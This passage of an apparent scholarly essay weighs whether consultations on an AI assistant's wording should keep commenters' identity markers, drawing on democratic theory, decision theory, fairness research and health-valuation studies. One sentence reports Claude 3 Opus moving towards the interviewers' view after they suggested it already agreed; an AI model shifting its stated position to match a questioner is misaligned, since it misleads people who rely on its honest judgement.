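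Consultations can apply the principle to many people without deciding exactly who belongs to the electorate. Fung and Gray point out that people can have influence in ways other than voting, such as speaking at a council meeting or having a right to make decision-makers review how a plan affects them. An agency can offer both. Mark Warren's chapter *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle* also narrows the group with a claim to people whose essential interests in developing themselves and directing their own lives are at stake. On that reading, a Deaf signer has a better claim than a hearing person who only finds the new wording unfamiliar.

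Somebody still has to judge whose interests are essential, and people who already have influence may not judge fairly. Goodin recalls in *Proximity Principle, Adieu* that before Britain's Reform Act of 1832, a radical newspaper expected newly enfranchised people to help others win the vote. But many middle-class voters turned out to prefer the institutions they had attacked. An agency that draws up its own list of affected groups has a similar problem, because the people it omits have no chance to object.

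Speaker markers can help with this. If the agency invites comments from anyone and keeps what commenters say about themselves, it can discover groups it didn't expect. A hospital booking clerk might write that the assistant's wording will decide whether she books an interpreter. The agency can learn how the rule affects her without having thought of clerks beforehand or giving her comment extra weight.

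### Influence in proportion to stakes

Brighouse and Fleurbaey, in *Democracy and Proportionality*, go further and argue that power over a decision should be proportional to each person's stake in it. A stake is the difference the decision makes to someone's interests, which they understand as human flourishing, so strong feelings about an issue aren't enough. They reject Mill's scheme, which tied votes to supposed competence, but they think unequal votes can express equal respect when stakes differ. Equal votes can fail to treat people's interests equally, because they can let people with little to lose outvote people with a great deal to lose.

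They support this with a theorem. Let Iᵢ(x) be how well person i's interests fare under option x, and let g be a concave function, which makes a given gain count for more when it goes to someone worse off. For a choice between x and y, give each person a voting weight of

|g(Iᵢ(x)) − g(Iᵢ(y))|.

If everybody votes according to their interests, weighted majority rule always chooses the option with the larger total of g(Iᵢ). Each person's weight is the size of the difference the choice makes to them, and their vote shows which option is better for them. Adding up the weighted votes therefore gives the total for x minus the total for y.

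Suppose, ignoring g, that the term "hearing impaired" lowers the wellbeing of two signers by six points each and raises that of three hearing people by one point each. Ordinary majority rule favours the term by 3–2, while the weighted vote rejects it by 12–3.

The proof is sound, but nobody has a list of such numbers. An official who could measure how much a rule matters to someone would usually know whether it helps or harms them, and would hardly need their vote. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby discuss an alternative from Goodin and Ana Tanasoca that gives everyone the same total voting power and lets them use more of it on the decisions that matter most to them, so no official has to estimate their stakes. But the method assumes a series of votes, and most people answer a consultation once.

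"As a Deaf person who signs" indicates only roughly how much the speaker has at stake. A signer who will never use the assistant has less at stake than one whose doctor's surgery is about to install it. Asking commenters whether they expect to use the assistant would distinguish the two better than their identity does.

Proportional weighting violates anonymity if the list contains only votes. If each entry also includes the voter's stake, two people can swap both without changing the weighted result, because people with equal stakes have equal power. Supporters of the two principles therefore disagree about whether a person's stake should be considered along with their view, but they agree that the person's name should make no difference.

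### When a group needs its own members present

Descriptive representation means that representatives share relevant characteristics or experiences with the people they represent. In *The Politics of Presence* (1995), the political theorist Anne Phillips argued that this matters because political programmes don't settle everything in advance. A party may have a detailed policy on wages but none on a problem that arises after the election. If no representative belongs to the group affected by that problem, it may never reach the agenda, even when the representatives mean well. Phillips denied that all members of a group share the same interests, and she wanted ideas to be represented as well as groups.

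In a 1999 article, Jane Mansbridge argued that the benefits of a group being represented by its own members can outweigh the drawbacks in four situations. Group members may distrust outsiders too much to communicate with them, or their interests may be "uncrystallized", meaning that parties and voters haven't yet formed clear positions on them. Other people may have long regarded the group as unfit to rule, or past discrimination may have left its members doubting that the political system is legitimate.

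Her example of an uncrystallized interest comes from the US Senate in 1993. Carol Moseley Braun, then its only Black member, persuaded colleagues not to renew a design patent for an emblem that included the Confederate flag. The issue hadn't featured in her election campaign, so voters could not have chosen her for her position on it.

Consultations often ask about matters of this kind. Few people have a settled view of what an AI assistant should call them until someone shows them a draft. But a commenter, unlike a senator, has no voters and no seat at later meetings. If the agency changes its proposal after the consultation closes, the Deaf participant can't point out that the new version is worse. Preserving her marker lets officials notice that she took part, but including Deaf people among those who write the final rule would better fit Phillips's argument.

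### Whose speech passes as reasonable

People can be included in a discussion and still not be taken seriously. In essays and a 2000 book, *Inclusion and Democracy*, the philosopher Iris Marion Young argued that discussions that seem open to everyone often reward speech that is calm, general and formal. Speakers who show anger or begin with their own case may lose credibility before anyone considers their point. People learn the favoured style through education and professional life, so favouring it benefits those who already have both. Young wanted discussion to make room for greeting, rhetoric and narrative alongside argument. She acknowledged that people can manipulate others with a story, but pointed out that they can do the same with an argument.

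Lynn Sanders's 1997 article "Against Deliberation" drew a related argument from studies of American juries, in which men and higher-status jurors tended to speak more. She doubted that telling people to deliberate would correct this, and proposed that supporters of democracy value testimony, in which people tell their story in their own way without first having to seek common ground. The jury studies are about spoken discussion, so they show less about written comments, where nobody can interrupt.

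Research on rulemaking offers similar evidence. The legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar examined comments on three American rules and found that agencies gave most attention to comments that showed knowledge of the law and offered structured arguments or examples. Organised groups wrote such comments far more often than individuals did. Yet lay people's comments nearly always raised concerns relevant to the agency's legal task, so relevance alone doesn't explain the difference in attention. Some of that difference may have been justified, because a comment that proposes specific wording is easier to act on.

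Sharoff (2026), in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, suggests that language models could help by turning lay commenters' personal stories into structured arguments, which formal institutions find easier to use. He also describes a project that simplifies official language for people with intellectual disabilities, older people and migrants. By the project's standards, 92% to 96% of sentences in sampled documents from the European Parliament and the United Nations needed simplifying.

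Young's argument supports simplifying official documents more than it supports rewriting citizens' comments. Simplifying a document requires the institution to adapt, whereas rewriting a comment changes the citizen's words and leaves the institution's preferences as they were. One man told the US Environmental Protection Agency to "hang tough" over its coal rules because "the coal people will fight you tooth and nail". A formal version would probably keep his support for stricter limits but omit his advice to withstand the industry's pressure. Speakers who want help with formal English should be able to get it, and a model that helps them can show them the result and ask whether it still says what they meant.

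### Speaking for a group

A commenter who writes "we" claims to speak for a group. Linda Alcoff's essay "The Problem of Speaking for Others", from the early 1990s, examines when anyone is entitled to do this. One of her cases is Anne Cameron, a white Canadian author who wrote first-person accounts of the lives of Indigenous women. At a feminist book fair in 1988, Indigenous writers asked her to "move over" because her books were making it harder for them to be heard, and she agreed.

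Alcoff argued against the view that people should speak only for themselves. Someone who says "I can only speak for myself" still influences how others see people like the speaker, and may be avoiding responsibility for people who can't speak safely. Group boundaries are also unclear, since everyone belongs to several groups at once. She recommended that speakers examine why they want to speak, consider how their position affects what their words mean, remain accountable for what they say, and look at the likely effects on the people they describe.

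By these standards the Deaf participant's "We don't" is reasonable, but it doesn't make her a representative. Other signers didn't choose her and can't remove her. If the agency counts comments, hers counts as one. An association's "we" can carry more authority if its members elected its officers or voted on the submission. The agency should ask whether they did, because some groups that claim a grassroots membership have almost none.

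Weighting by group, which some systems for collecting public views already do, also forces the agency to decide who belongs to each group. A deaf man who lip-reads and doesn't consider himself culturally Deaf might be put in a "Deaf community" category whose typical views he opposes. Mansbridge acknowledged this problem and warned that descriptive representation can encourage the belief that members of a group share an essential nature. Young tried to avoid it by arguing that people in the same social position have similar starting points but can reach different conclusions.

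Her distinction helps when officials read comments, because they can expect Deaf signers to know similar situations without expecting them to agree. It is less useful for a weighting formula, which has to put each person in or out of a category. Letting people describe themselves, or asking about circumstances with questions such as "Do you use sign language at medical appointments?", reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Anyone who declines to answer gets the default weight, and people have a reason to lie once answering a certain way gives them more influence.

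### A comment is not a vote

American rulemaking law clearly distinguishes comments from votes. Before making a rule, most federal agencies must publish a proposal and consider the "data, views, or arguments" that the public submits. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026), a study of millions of comments, quotes this phrase from the law. Data from one engineer can change a rule that thousands of people support, and an argument gets no better when more people copy it. But it can matter how many people hold a view and who they are.

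Courts have refused to treat the comment process as a vote. In 1987 a federal appeals court wrote that it isn't one in which "the majority of commenters prevail by sheer weight of numbers". Agencies have made full use of this freedom. When the Federal Communications Commission considered relaxing its limits on media ownership in 2003, it received over a million comments, 99.9% of them opposed, and kept to its position. The National Park Service received 7,600 comments on a plan to allow jet skis in two areas of Assateague, an island seashore. Of these, 7,264 wanted a complete ban and about 170 supported the plan. According to Mendelson, the Park Service discussed safety and crowding in the final rule but never addressed the general opposition.

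Mendelson agrees with the courts that comments shouldn't decide the outcome, but she objects that agencies treat value questions as if they were technical. Chemists can estimate how many cancers a level of arsenic in drinking water will cause, but their training doesn't equip them to judge how much risk is tolerable. The public's views are relevant to such questions, and a comment on a specific proposal expresses them more precisely than a vote for a president. Mendelson therefore wants agencies to respond to a large volume of comments by inquiring further, through polls, focus groups or discussion among senior officials.

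Her best example is about airbags. In 1997 the US road safety regulator received 700 comments, about 600 of them from the general public, on whether to allow switches that turn airbags off. Nearly all of these members of the public wanted any car owner to be able to have a switch. The regulator thought people were overestimating the danger and held focus groups, where participants said better information would help. It then sharply restricted the switches but launched a public education campaign. The commenters didn't get what they asked for, but the regulator took their fear seriously enough to investigate the reasons for it.

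Critics object that commenters are self-selected and that many send text somebody else wrote. *Public Pressure* finds that most comments on federal rules belong to organised campaigns and resemble signatures on a petition. Mendelson replies that people rarely sign a letter they disagree with, and that campaigns partly offset the advantages of regulated businesses. Her reply depends on each name belonging to a real person. In The Regulatory Review's *Democracy, Rulemaking, and Outpourings of Comments* (2021), she notes that a 2017 proceeding on internet regulation drew over 20 million comments. Investigators later found that most were fake.

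Mendelson's proposal could leave out small groups. She suggests that agencies give comments special attention when they are numerous, largely agree, fall within the agency's legal powers, make a coherent case and depart from the agency's plan. Deaf signers could meet the last three conditions and fail the first two because there are few of them. Her argument protects a public that an agency has ignored, but a small affected group also needs some version of the all-affected principle.

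### Counting and deliberating

In her article, Mansbridge argued that a group needs members in proportion to its size when a legislature adds up votes, but that when the legislature deliberates, one member may be enough to introduce a point that others missed. She thought a group would often need more in practice, partly because its members disagree with each other and partly because a lone speaker is easy to ignore.

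| Consideration | When officials count positions | When officials look for reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | Each person's position counts once, whoever holds it | Doesn't apply, because reasons aren't votes |
| All-affected principle | Helps decide whom to include | Prompts a search for affected people who haven't replied |
| Proportional stakes | Could justify unequal weights if someone could measure the stakes | Justifies more effort to understand those with most to lose |
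| Descriptive representation | Calls for numbers in proportion to the group's size | Calls for enough members to show where they disagree |
| Young and Sanders on style | Matters little once people are ticking boxes | Calls for attention to stories and informal speech |
| Fear of reprisal | Supports separating names from positions | Supports hiding names but may require vaguer reasons |

In many consultations, officials invite reasons, and then software sorts the comments into themes and reports how many people raised each one. The chart looks like a vote, although nobody defined an electorate or told participants that they were voting. If hearing respondents outnumber Deaf respondents by twenty to one, an objection raised by every Deaf respondent and nobody else will appear on the chart as the view of about 5%.

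## A formal account of what removing markers loses and gains

A pooled figure misleads more when the groups' answers differ more. In an invented example, an agency receives 1,000 comments on whether its assistant should say "hearing impaired". Forty come from Deaf signers, and 32 of them (80%) object to the term. The other 960 come from people with some hearing loss who don't sign, and 48 of them (5%) object. That makes 80 objections in all, or 8%.

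If the agency strips the markers before anyone reads the comments, it learns the 8% but not the 80%. Knowing from another source that 40 of the writers were signers wouldn't help much, because the 80 objections could include all 40 signers' comments or none of them.

The loss matters if it changes what the agency does. Suppose the assistant will refer to each of the 1,000 commenters. Using the term lowers each objector's wellbeing by five points, and avoiding it lowers everyone else's by one point because it is the term they know. With stripped comments, the agency has to choose one rule for everybody. Using the term lowers total wellbeing by 400 points and avoiding it lowers the total by 920, so the agency uses it. With markers, the agency can avoid the term for signers, for a loss of 8 points, and use it for everyone else, for a loss of 240. This two-part rule lowers total wellbeing by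 248 points instead of 400.

### Why an ideal reader never gains from stripping

Anyone with the original comment can produce the stripped version, but nobody can recover the original from it. Statisticians call the stripped version a garbling of the original, meaning that someone can compute it from the original, perhaps with some random noise. *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* (2026) restates David Blackwell's 1953 theorem that a Bayesian decision maker expects to do at least as well with a signal as with a garbling of it, whatever the decision. A Bayesian decision maker revises her beliefs exactly as probability theory requires and then picks the best option. *Multi-agent decision making* (2026) likewise states that expected utility under garbling "can only stay the same or decrease".

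I. J. Good gave a short proof of a closely related result in 1967, which Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out. Let H₁, H₂ and so on be the possible facts, let E₁, E₂ and so on be the things a reader might observe, and let uᵢⱼ be the value of act j if fact i holds. Define

f(j, k) = Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) P(Eₖ | Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ,

which is what act j contributes to the expected result through the cases where the reader observes Eₖ. A reader who sees the evidence can choose the best act for each observation, while one who doesn't has to choose a single act for all of them. Good's result is that

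Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k).

The left side can't be smaller than the right, because the informed reader could choose the same act every time. In the illustration, Eₖ is whether a commenter signs, and the left side is −248 and the right side −400, counted over 1,000 people.

The two sides are equal if one act is best whatever the reader observes. The Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, who anticipated Good's argument in 1931, gave an example that illustrates this. A card from a full pack lies face down, so the probability that it is a court card (a jack, queen or king) is 3/13, or about 23%. Then someone notices a mark on its back and knows that only a fifth of marked cards are court cards. If a bet that pays a dollar on a court card costs 22 cents, the mark turns it from a good bet into a bad one. If it costs 10 cents, it is worth taking either way, so the mark makes no difference. Similarly,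 if avoiding "hearing impaired" had no downside for anyone, the agency would avoid it for everyone, with or without markers.

The argument that information can't hurt assumes that, in the statistician Leonard Savage's words, "the person is free to ignore the observation" (quoted in Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*). A prejudiced reader may not be free to ignore it, since she can't choose to be unaffected by reading "y'all". The argument also assumes that she will choose the option she expects to be best, that the information doesn't change what she wants, and that reading it takes no time or effort.

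### Readers who believe too little or too much

Suppose the official reading the 1,000 comments believes only half of the signers' objections. She counts 16 and concludes that 40% of signers object, which is half the true figure but still eight times the rate among everyone else. She still chooses the right rule, because using the term for signers now seems to lose 80 points and avoiding it 24. She would choose wrongly only if she believed fewer than seven of the 32 objections. Even then she would use the term for everybody, as she would have done with stripped comments.

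The same disbelief does more damage when the marker is irrelevant. Suppose the agency also asks whether the assistant should begin each answer with a short summary. This time 400 of the 1,000 commenters identify themselves as Deaf, and both groups split evenly, so 200 marked and 300 unmarked comments support the idea. True support is 50%. If the official believes half of the marked supporters and counts the others as not supporting it, she counts 100 plus 300 supporters, or 40%. She would have gotten the correct figure by stripping the markers, or by setting aside half of the marked comments on both sides, which would leave 400 supporters out of 800.

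Even on the first question, the official would have done better with stripped comments if she had needed only the overall rate of objection, because her disbelief lowers her estimate of that rate from 8% to 6.4%.

Economists say people underreact to evidence when they move their belief in the right direction but not far enough, and overreact when they move it too far. On the first question, the markers should have moved the official's estimate for signers from 8% to 80%, but she underreacted and stopped at 40%. On the second question, the markers shouldn't have moved her estimate at all, so any movement was an overreaction.

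In *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, the economist Whitmeyer (2023) explains why overreacting to evidence is more dangerous than underreacting. In his example, a gamble gains 20 if some claim is true and loses 30 if it is false, so it is worth taking only if the claim is more than 60% likely. Someone who thinks the claim is 50% likely receives evidence that should raise her estimate to about 56%. She raises it to 62.5% instead, takes the gamble and loses about 1.9 on average. Without the evidence, she would have declined and lost nothing. Someone who underreacts can miss good gambles, but on average she is never worse off than with no evidence.

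But she can do worse with detailed evidence than with a coarser version of it. Whitmeyer describes someone who moves only halfway from her starting belief of 50% to the correct one. Detailed evidence puts the correct probability at 0%, 62.5% or 87.5%, each equally often. At 62.5% she should take the gamble, but she believes the claim is only 56% likely and declines, so her average gain is about 4.6. If someone merges the two favourable results into one, the correct probability is 75%, and she takes the gamble in both cases and gains 5. He proves that, with one minor exception, every reader who distorts the correct belief in a consistent way will do better with less information in some decision. This rules out a general claim that markers can only help real readers, but it doesn't show that removing them would help in a particular consultation.

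A reader can also give a marker too much weight, as the critics of deference fear. If the official gives the signers' objections so much weight that she bans "hearing impaired" for everybody, the loss is 920 points, more than twice the 400 that would be lost by stripping the markers.

In all these cases, the net benefit of keeping markers is the gain an ideal reader would get from them minus whatever the actual reader loses by mishandling them. On the first question, the ideal gain is 152 points. The official who believes half of the signers' objections loses none of it, while the one who bans the term loses 672 points and ends up 520 worse off than with stripped comments. Neither the gain nor the loss can be negative, so people who agree on the mathematics can still disagree about stripping if they have different opinions of the reader. The formula assumes that the actual reader handles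 stripped comments correctly. This may be optimistic, because Caton and Haas (2020) note in *Fairness in Machine Learning* that other words can act as proxies for a deleted identity.

### Counterfeit markers

Now suppose that 40 people who have never signed write in claiming to be Deaf signers and say that they don't mind the term. The share of apparent signers who object falls from 80% to 40%, since 32 objections now come from 80 people. The pooled figure falls only from 8% to 7.7%. An impostor affects the figure for a small group much more than the figure for everybody.

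The agency would still reach the right decision in this case, because using the term for apparent signers would seem to lose 160 points and avoiding it 48. Reversing the result would take 153 such impostors, but far fewer could reverse a closer decision. The pooled figure is harder to manipulate only because no single comment, including one from a real signer, can change it much.

An ideal reader who knew how common impostors were could allow for them and still do at least as well with markers as without. But the number of impostors may depend on how much attention markers get. *Bayesian Elicitation* (Whitmeyer 2019) describes a company whose head office wants to close a branch only if it isn't viable. The branch has a two-thirds chance of being viable, and its manager knows whether it is but wants it to stay open regardless. He would normally buy new equipment only if the branch were viable,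 but if head office can see what he buys, he will buy it anyway to make the branch look viable. Head office then learns nothing from the purchase, so it keeps the branch open and is right two-thirds of the time.

Head office does better by putting a neutral middle manager between itself and the branch manager. If the branch manager doesn't invest, the middle manager reports "bad" half the time and "fine" the other half. If he does invest, the middle manager always reports "fine". The manager of a failing branch now has a good enough chance of escaping notice that he stops pretending, and head office makes the right choice five times in six. Hiding his decision completely would bring that back down to two in three, because he would be honest but head office would never learn what he decided.

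This suggests that an agency worried about impostors might do best to keep markers but limit their influence. It could, for example, announce in advance that a standpoint cue will prompt a follow-up survey but won't decide anything by itself. The comparison is loose, because the branch manager is one person with a known motive, while commenters have many motives and most may never learn how the agency reads their comments.

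Taylor and Yildirim (2011), in *Subjective Performance and the Value of Blind Evaluation*, find a similar trade-off when an evaluator decides whether to learn the ability of the people whose projects she judges. If she knows it, she is too lenient with the most able, and blind review often gives people better incentives. But blind review also "ignores valuable information", so she is more likely to prefer it when she can judge a project's quality accurately from the project itself. An official can judge the trucker's story about the exit ramp from the comment itself, but can't judge "We don't" that way.

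### What happens if the identity changes

We can test whether a reader is mishandling a marker by changing the marker and seeing whether the reader's response changes. Garg, Perot and colleagues did this in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (2018) with toxicity classifiers, models that estimate whether a comment is rude enough to drive people out of a discussion. Their ordinary model rated "Some people are gay" 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%.

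They proposed a standard called counterfactual token fairness. Let x be a comment, let x′ be the same comment with one identity word from a fixed list swapped for another, and let f be the model's score. The model meets the standard if

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε

for every such pair, where ε is a small permitted difference.

The simplest way to meet it is a method called blindness, which replaces every identity word on the list with the same placeholder. The model can tell that a comment mentions a group but not which one, so the difference is always zero. But the blind model rated both sentences 61% likely to be toxic, which made a harmless remark about straight people look suspicious. It was also no fairer than the ordinary model for identity words that weren't on the list. Swapping single words also can't handle pairs such as "Christians go to church" and "Jews go to temple", where the place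 of worship reveals the group.

A further drawback, which matters more for consultations, is that changing the identity in a comment sometimes should change the answer. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals. "That's so gay" is a common insult and "That's so straight" isn't, so a model that scores them equally is wrong. In another method, they trained a model to give similar scores to swapped pairs. The strictest version missed 83 toxic comments with identity words that the ordinary model had caught, and one of the researchers judged that 27 of these had asymmetric counterfactuals. The strictest version also corrected 20 of the ordinary model's mistakes, none of which involved an asymmetric pair. A standard measure of overall accuracy hardly changed, so it would not have revealed the problem. The models are old and one person made the judgements, so the counts are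 weak evidence about current systems, but the distinction between symmetric and asymmetric pairs doesn't depend on the counts.

The invented consultation has both kinds of pair. If someone writes "As a Deaf person who signs, I found that your feedback link is broken", the agency should believe it just as readily from a hearing person, so a reader who responds differently to the two versions is biased. If the comment is "As a Deaf person who signs, I can tell you that we don't use that term", changing the writer to a hearing person removes most of the reason to believe it, and a reader who responds identically to both versions has overlooked that difference. Removing the identity marker would turn this second comment into a statement that members of some group don't use the term, and the agency couldn't tell whether the term describes that group.

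Political weight can still differ within the first pair. If the broken link led to the only sign-language version of the consultation, a Deaf signer would have a stronger claim to extra time to respond.

### Ignoring identity as a decision

In *From Bias Mitigation to Bias Negotiation*, Dunivin, Han and Bollenbacher (2026) argue that leaving identity out is never neutral. A language model that interprets social situations has to decide what is relevant, and too little attention to identity "becomes a substantive stance". They say developers have mostly treated identity as a source of harmful patterns to suppress. In their example, a model helps to assess a child's behaviour. Gender affects how children show distress and how readily adults suspect autism, so a model that ignores gender may repeat a long-standing failure to recognise some children's difficulties.

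They call their alternative bias negotiation. The model assesses whether identity is relevant and weighs the harm of ignoring it ("harm by omission") against the harm of invoking it, such as stereotyping ("harm by invocation"). It can then use identity, ask for more information, or "bracket" identity by declining to use it and explaining why. They accept that identity will often be irrelevant, for instance when someone wants help with code.

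Their experiments offer little support for the argument. In interviews from November 2024, several chatbots described the need for balance. One of them, Claude 3 Opus, at first rejected any focus on social groups, then moved towards the researchers' view after the interviewer suggested that it already found gender useful. In another test, GPT-4o guessed the gender of people who had written angry reviews of doctors. Its accuracy rose from 53% to 62% when the prompt told it to consider emotion and style. This suggests that a model can use style as a clue to identity, but it doesn't show that doing so leads to better decisions.

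The reasoning is stronger, and the illustration supports part of it. An agency that strips comments and applies the 8% figure to everyone assumes that signers answer like other people. The same assumption would have been correct for the question about summaries, so a decision to ignore identity can be substantive and still do no harm. Dunivin and colleagues allow for this, since bracketing is one of their options.

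### When stripping helps, harms or makes no difference

Peer reviewers face a similar choice when they assess research without knowing who wrote it. *No peeking peer review and presumptive blinding* defines blinding as the removal of "task-irrelevant information". If a marker is irrelevant to the task, removing it loses nothing and protects against a reader who would misuse it. Whether it is irrelevant depends on the claim, the reader and what the agency can do with the answer.

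| Situation | Effect of stripping on the decision |
|---|---|
| Groups differ, the agency can treat them differently, and the reader is fair or only somewhat sceptical | Harms |
| One option is best whatever the markers show, and the reader would choose it either way | None |
| The marker is irrelevant and the reader ignores it | None |
| The marker is irrelevant and the reader believes marked speakers less | Helps |
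| The reader applies one group's view to everyone | Helps if the pooled figure leads to a better rule |
| Many markers are false and the agency can't check or allow for them | Can help, but hides real differences too |

An agency doesn't yet know which row applies when it decides whether to strip markers from comments. A pooled objection rate of 8% could come from two groups that disagree sharply or from two groups that each object at 8%, and only someone with the markers can tell which. Masking lets the agency find out, as long as a scorer can answer the question from the words alone. This is usually possible when the question is whether a comment objects to the term.

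## Studies comparing affected people's judgements with other people's

The consultation's objection rates of 80% and 5% were invented, but researchers have measured real differences between affected people and others in two fields. Health economists ask patients and the general public how bad various illnesses are, and computer scientists ask people of different backgrounds which online posts are offensive. Such a difference makes a marker like "as a patient" useful as evidence only if the difference has a relevant cause, such as knowing what an illness is like. If patients gave higher ratings only because they used the scale differently, a reader would learn nothing about the illness from the marker.

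### Trading years of life for health

A health service that can't afford every treatment has to compare treatments that do different things, such as relieving pain and prolonging life. Many use the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which multiplies each year of life by a score for the person's health that year. Full health scores 1 and being dead scores 0.

One common way to find these numbers is time trade-off. As *Health State Utilities Associated With Treatment Burden in Cystic Fibrosis* describes it, an interviewer offers a choice between a fixed number of years in poor health and a variable number of years in full health. The interviewer changes the number of healthy years until the person finds the two options equally good. The value of a year in poor health is then the number of healthy years divided by the number of years in poor health. For example, someone who finds seven healthy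 years as good as ten years with severe arthritis gives a year with severe arthritis a value of 0.7.

Small differences in these values can have large effects. Suppose two treatments for the same illness each cost £60,000. One cures it for ten years, and the other gives a patient ten extra years of life with the illness.

| Value of a year with the illness | QALYs from the cure | Cost per QALY | QALYs from the extra years | Cost per QALY |
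|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 3.0 | £20,000 | 7.0 | about £8,600 |
| 0.75 | 2.5 | £24,000 | 7.5 | £8,000 |
| 0.94 | 0.6 | £100,000 | 9.4 | about £6,400 |

When patients report that they are living well with an illness, they raise the value given to life with it, which weakens the economic case for curing the illness but strengthens the case for keeping people with it alive.

### How far patients and the public differ

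The second and third rows of the table add gaps of 0.05 and 0.24 to the first. Both come from Peeters and Stiggelbout (2010). *Health State Valuations of Patients and the General Public Analytically Compared* combined 30 studies of patients and people without the illness. Patients gave health states higher values, by an average of 0.05 under time trade-off. The difference was similar when people marked a point on a line, but close to zero when they had to say what risk of death they would accept for a chance of full health. Across all methods, the gap was 0.20 standard deviations, or a fifth of the typical spread of answers within a group.

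The larger figure of 0.24 comes from studies in which patients valued their own health and other people valued a description. When both groups valued a description, the gap was only 0.02. This suggests that being a patient matters less than judging one's own life. *Experience-based utility and own health state valuation* likewise separates whose values to use from which state they should value. But only three time trade-off estimates involved patients' own health, and the contrast was no longer statistically significant after Peeters and Stiggelbout corrected for multiple tests.

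If the contrast is real, officials should read standpoint cues differently depending on whether the commenter is giving an opinion of a text or describing their own experience. The phrase "As someone with arthritis" would add little to a commenter's opinion of a paragraph about arthritis, but more to an account of the commenter's own week.

An earlier review by Dolders and colleagues, *A meta-analysis demonstrates no significant differences between patient and population preferences*, reached the opposite overall conclusion. Peeters and Stiggelbout point out that it covered only 11 studies and sometimes counted several results from the same people as independent. Their larger review probably estimates the average difference better, but its studies varied so much that the average is a poor guide to any one illness.

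Whether the public gives a health state a higher or lower value than affected people do depends on the illness. *Differences in health state valuation for small, low-risk thyroid cancer* found that the public gave lower values than survivors did, but it also cites a study in which the public gave higher values than patients with breast or colorectal cancer did. In *Development of a value-based scoring system for the MobQoL-7D*, the British public rated most states of impaired mobility as worse than people with impaired mobility did. The average difference was 0.039, which the researchers think is probably large enough to matter to a patient.

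Groups can also disagree about what makes an illness bad. *Investigating the Importance of EQ-5D Domains and Two Bolt-On Items* (2025) found that people with acute leukaemia gave less weight than the public to mobility and self-care, and relatively more to pain and anxiety. An average over many conditions could hide this. In a study described in ISPOR's *Differences Between Patients' And General Population's Measures Of Quality Of Life* (2014), values based on experience were higher for most health states but gave most disease groups a lower quality of life. That can happen if most of the patients were in the other states.

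### Adaptation and failures of imagination

Patients may give higher values because they have adapted. They find new activities, acquire skills or change what they want, so life with the illness improves. Healthy people may also misjudge what the illness would be like because they focus on what it would take away and overlook what it would leave unchanged, which psychologists call a focusing illusion. Both explanations could be true, and healthy people may also fail to foresee that they would adapt.

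In *Mind the gap* (2011), Peeters tested several explanations and found support mainly for these two. In one study, people with rheumatoid arthritis named what had mattered to them in the past week, and members of the public did the same while imagining they had the disease. The public mostly named parts of life that arthritis makes worse, while the patients named both good and bad things, so they didn't seem to be ignoring the drawbacks.

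Another study compared patients, their partners and the public. Patients gave the highest values, the public gave the lowest, and partners came in between. Adding details to the description of the illness made little difference, which suggests that the public's lower values weren't due to a lack of written information. The partners' values suggest that people can learn part of what patients know by living with them, much as the hearing interpreter in the invented consultation learned from her work.

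Peeters also followed people with recent spinal cord injuries. The value they gave their own health under time trade-off changed more than their gains in independence could explain, and part of the change matched how well they felt they had adjusted. Their values for a hypothetical condition stayed the same, which counts against the idea that they had just started using the scale differently. But their ratings of their own health on a line showed no such change, so the evidence for adaptation depends partly on the method.

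Patients can make mistakes about adaptation too. People who had recently had an amputation or colostomy expected large improvements and later remembered them, but their reports at the time showed little change. Adaptation may also be incomplete. Peeters cites surveys in Germany and Britain in which people who became severely disabled were no more satisfied with their lives seven years later than in the first year.

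What people say can fit either explanation. In Peeters's example, a healthy person who imagines having arthritis mentions no longer being able to play soccer. The person may have forgotten the rest of life, or may not have realised that they could come to enjoy watching soccer instead. Krabbe, Tromp and colleagues (2011), in *Are patients' judgments of health status really different from the general population?*, suspected that measurement methods cause most of the differences. The near-zero gap when people valued the same descriptions fits that suspicion, but it would also fit an explanation based on experience.

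Even clear evidence of adaptation wouldn't settle whose values are more accurate. Helgesson, Ernstsson and colleagues reviewed 82 papers on that question in *Whom should we ask?* (2020) and found that both sides cite adaptation. Supporters of patients' values describe a paralysed former cyclist who takes up wheelchair sport, and argue that healthy people overlook such possibilities. Their opponents describe patients who have forgotten what full health is like or have lowered their expectations. Peeters considers the focusing illusion an error but thinks adaptation is a real change in someone's quality of life, which a measure of it should include.

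A comment that describes a patient's daily life can show whether the patient has learned to do more or has given up hoping to, which a value of 0.8 can't show.

### Whose values should set health spending

In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) bases its decisions on the public's values. It uses the EQ-5D, a questionnaire in which patients report on their mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression. A formula called a value set then turns their answers into a single number, based on how bad members of the public judge each described state of health to be.

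NICE began using a new value set for the EQ-5D-5L health questionnaire on 27 August 2026 (Cheng, Li and Thakumar, 2026, *EQ-5D population norms for England*). To create it, researchers interviewed 1,200 adults from across the UK, each of whom valued ten health states by time trade-off (*A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L*). The questionnaire can describe 3,125 states, so a statistical model supplies values for the states nobody valued. Sweden's Dental and Pharmaceutical Benefits Agency, by contrast, prefers values from people who have the condition.

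Helgesson and colleagues conclude, with reservations, that patients are the more accurate source because they know more about their own state. They also point out that many arguments for using the public's values concern a different issue. Taxpayers may have a right to influence how a health service spends their money, but they don't learn what an illness is like by paying for its treatment. In the terms used here, paying gives their views political weight but not evidential weight. A health service could therefore learn from patients how bad each condition is and let the public decide how to prioritise the conditions.

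Patients tend to rate their health higher than other people do, which counts against critics' worry that patients' interest in getting treatment biases their ratings. A patient who wanted to strengthen the case for a cure would exaggerate how bad the illness is. This reply is weaker for treatments that prolong life, because rating one's health highly strengthens the case for them. Healthy people's judgements have limitations too, because severe conditions can seem alike to people who don't have them. They may think paralysis on one side of the body is about as bad with or without the loss of speech, while someone who is paralysed knows how much speech matters.

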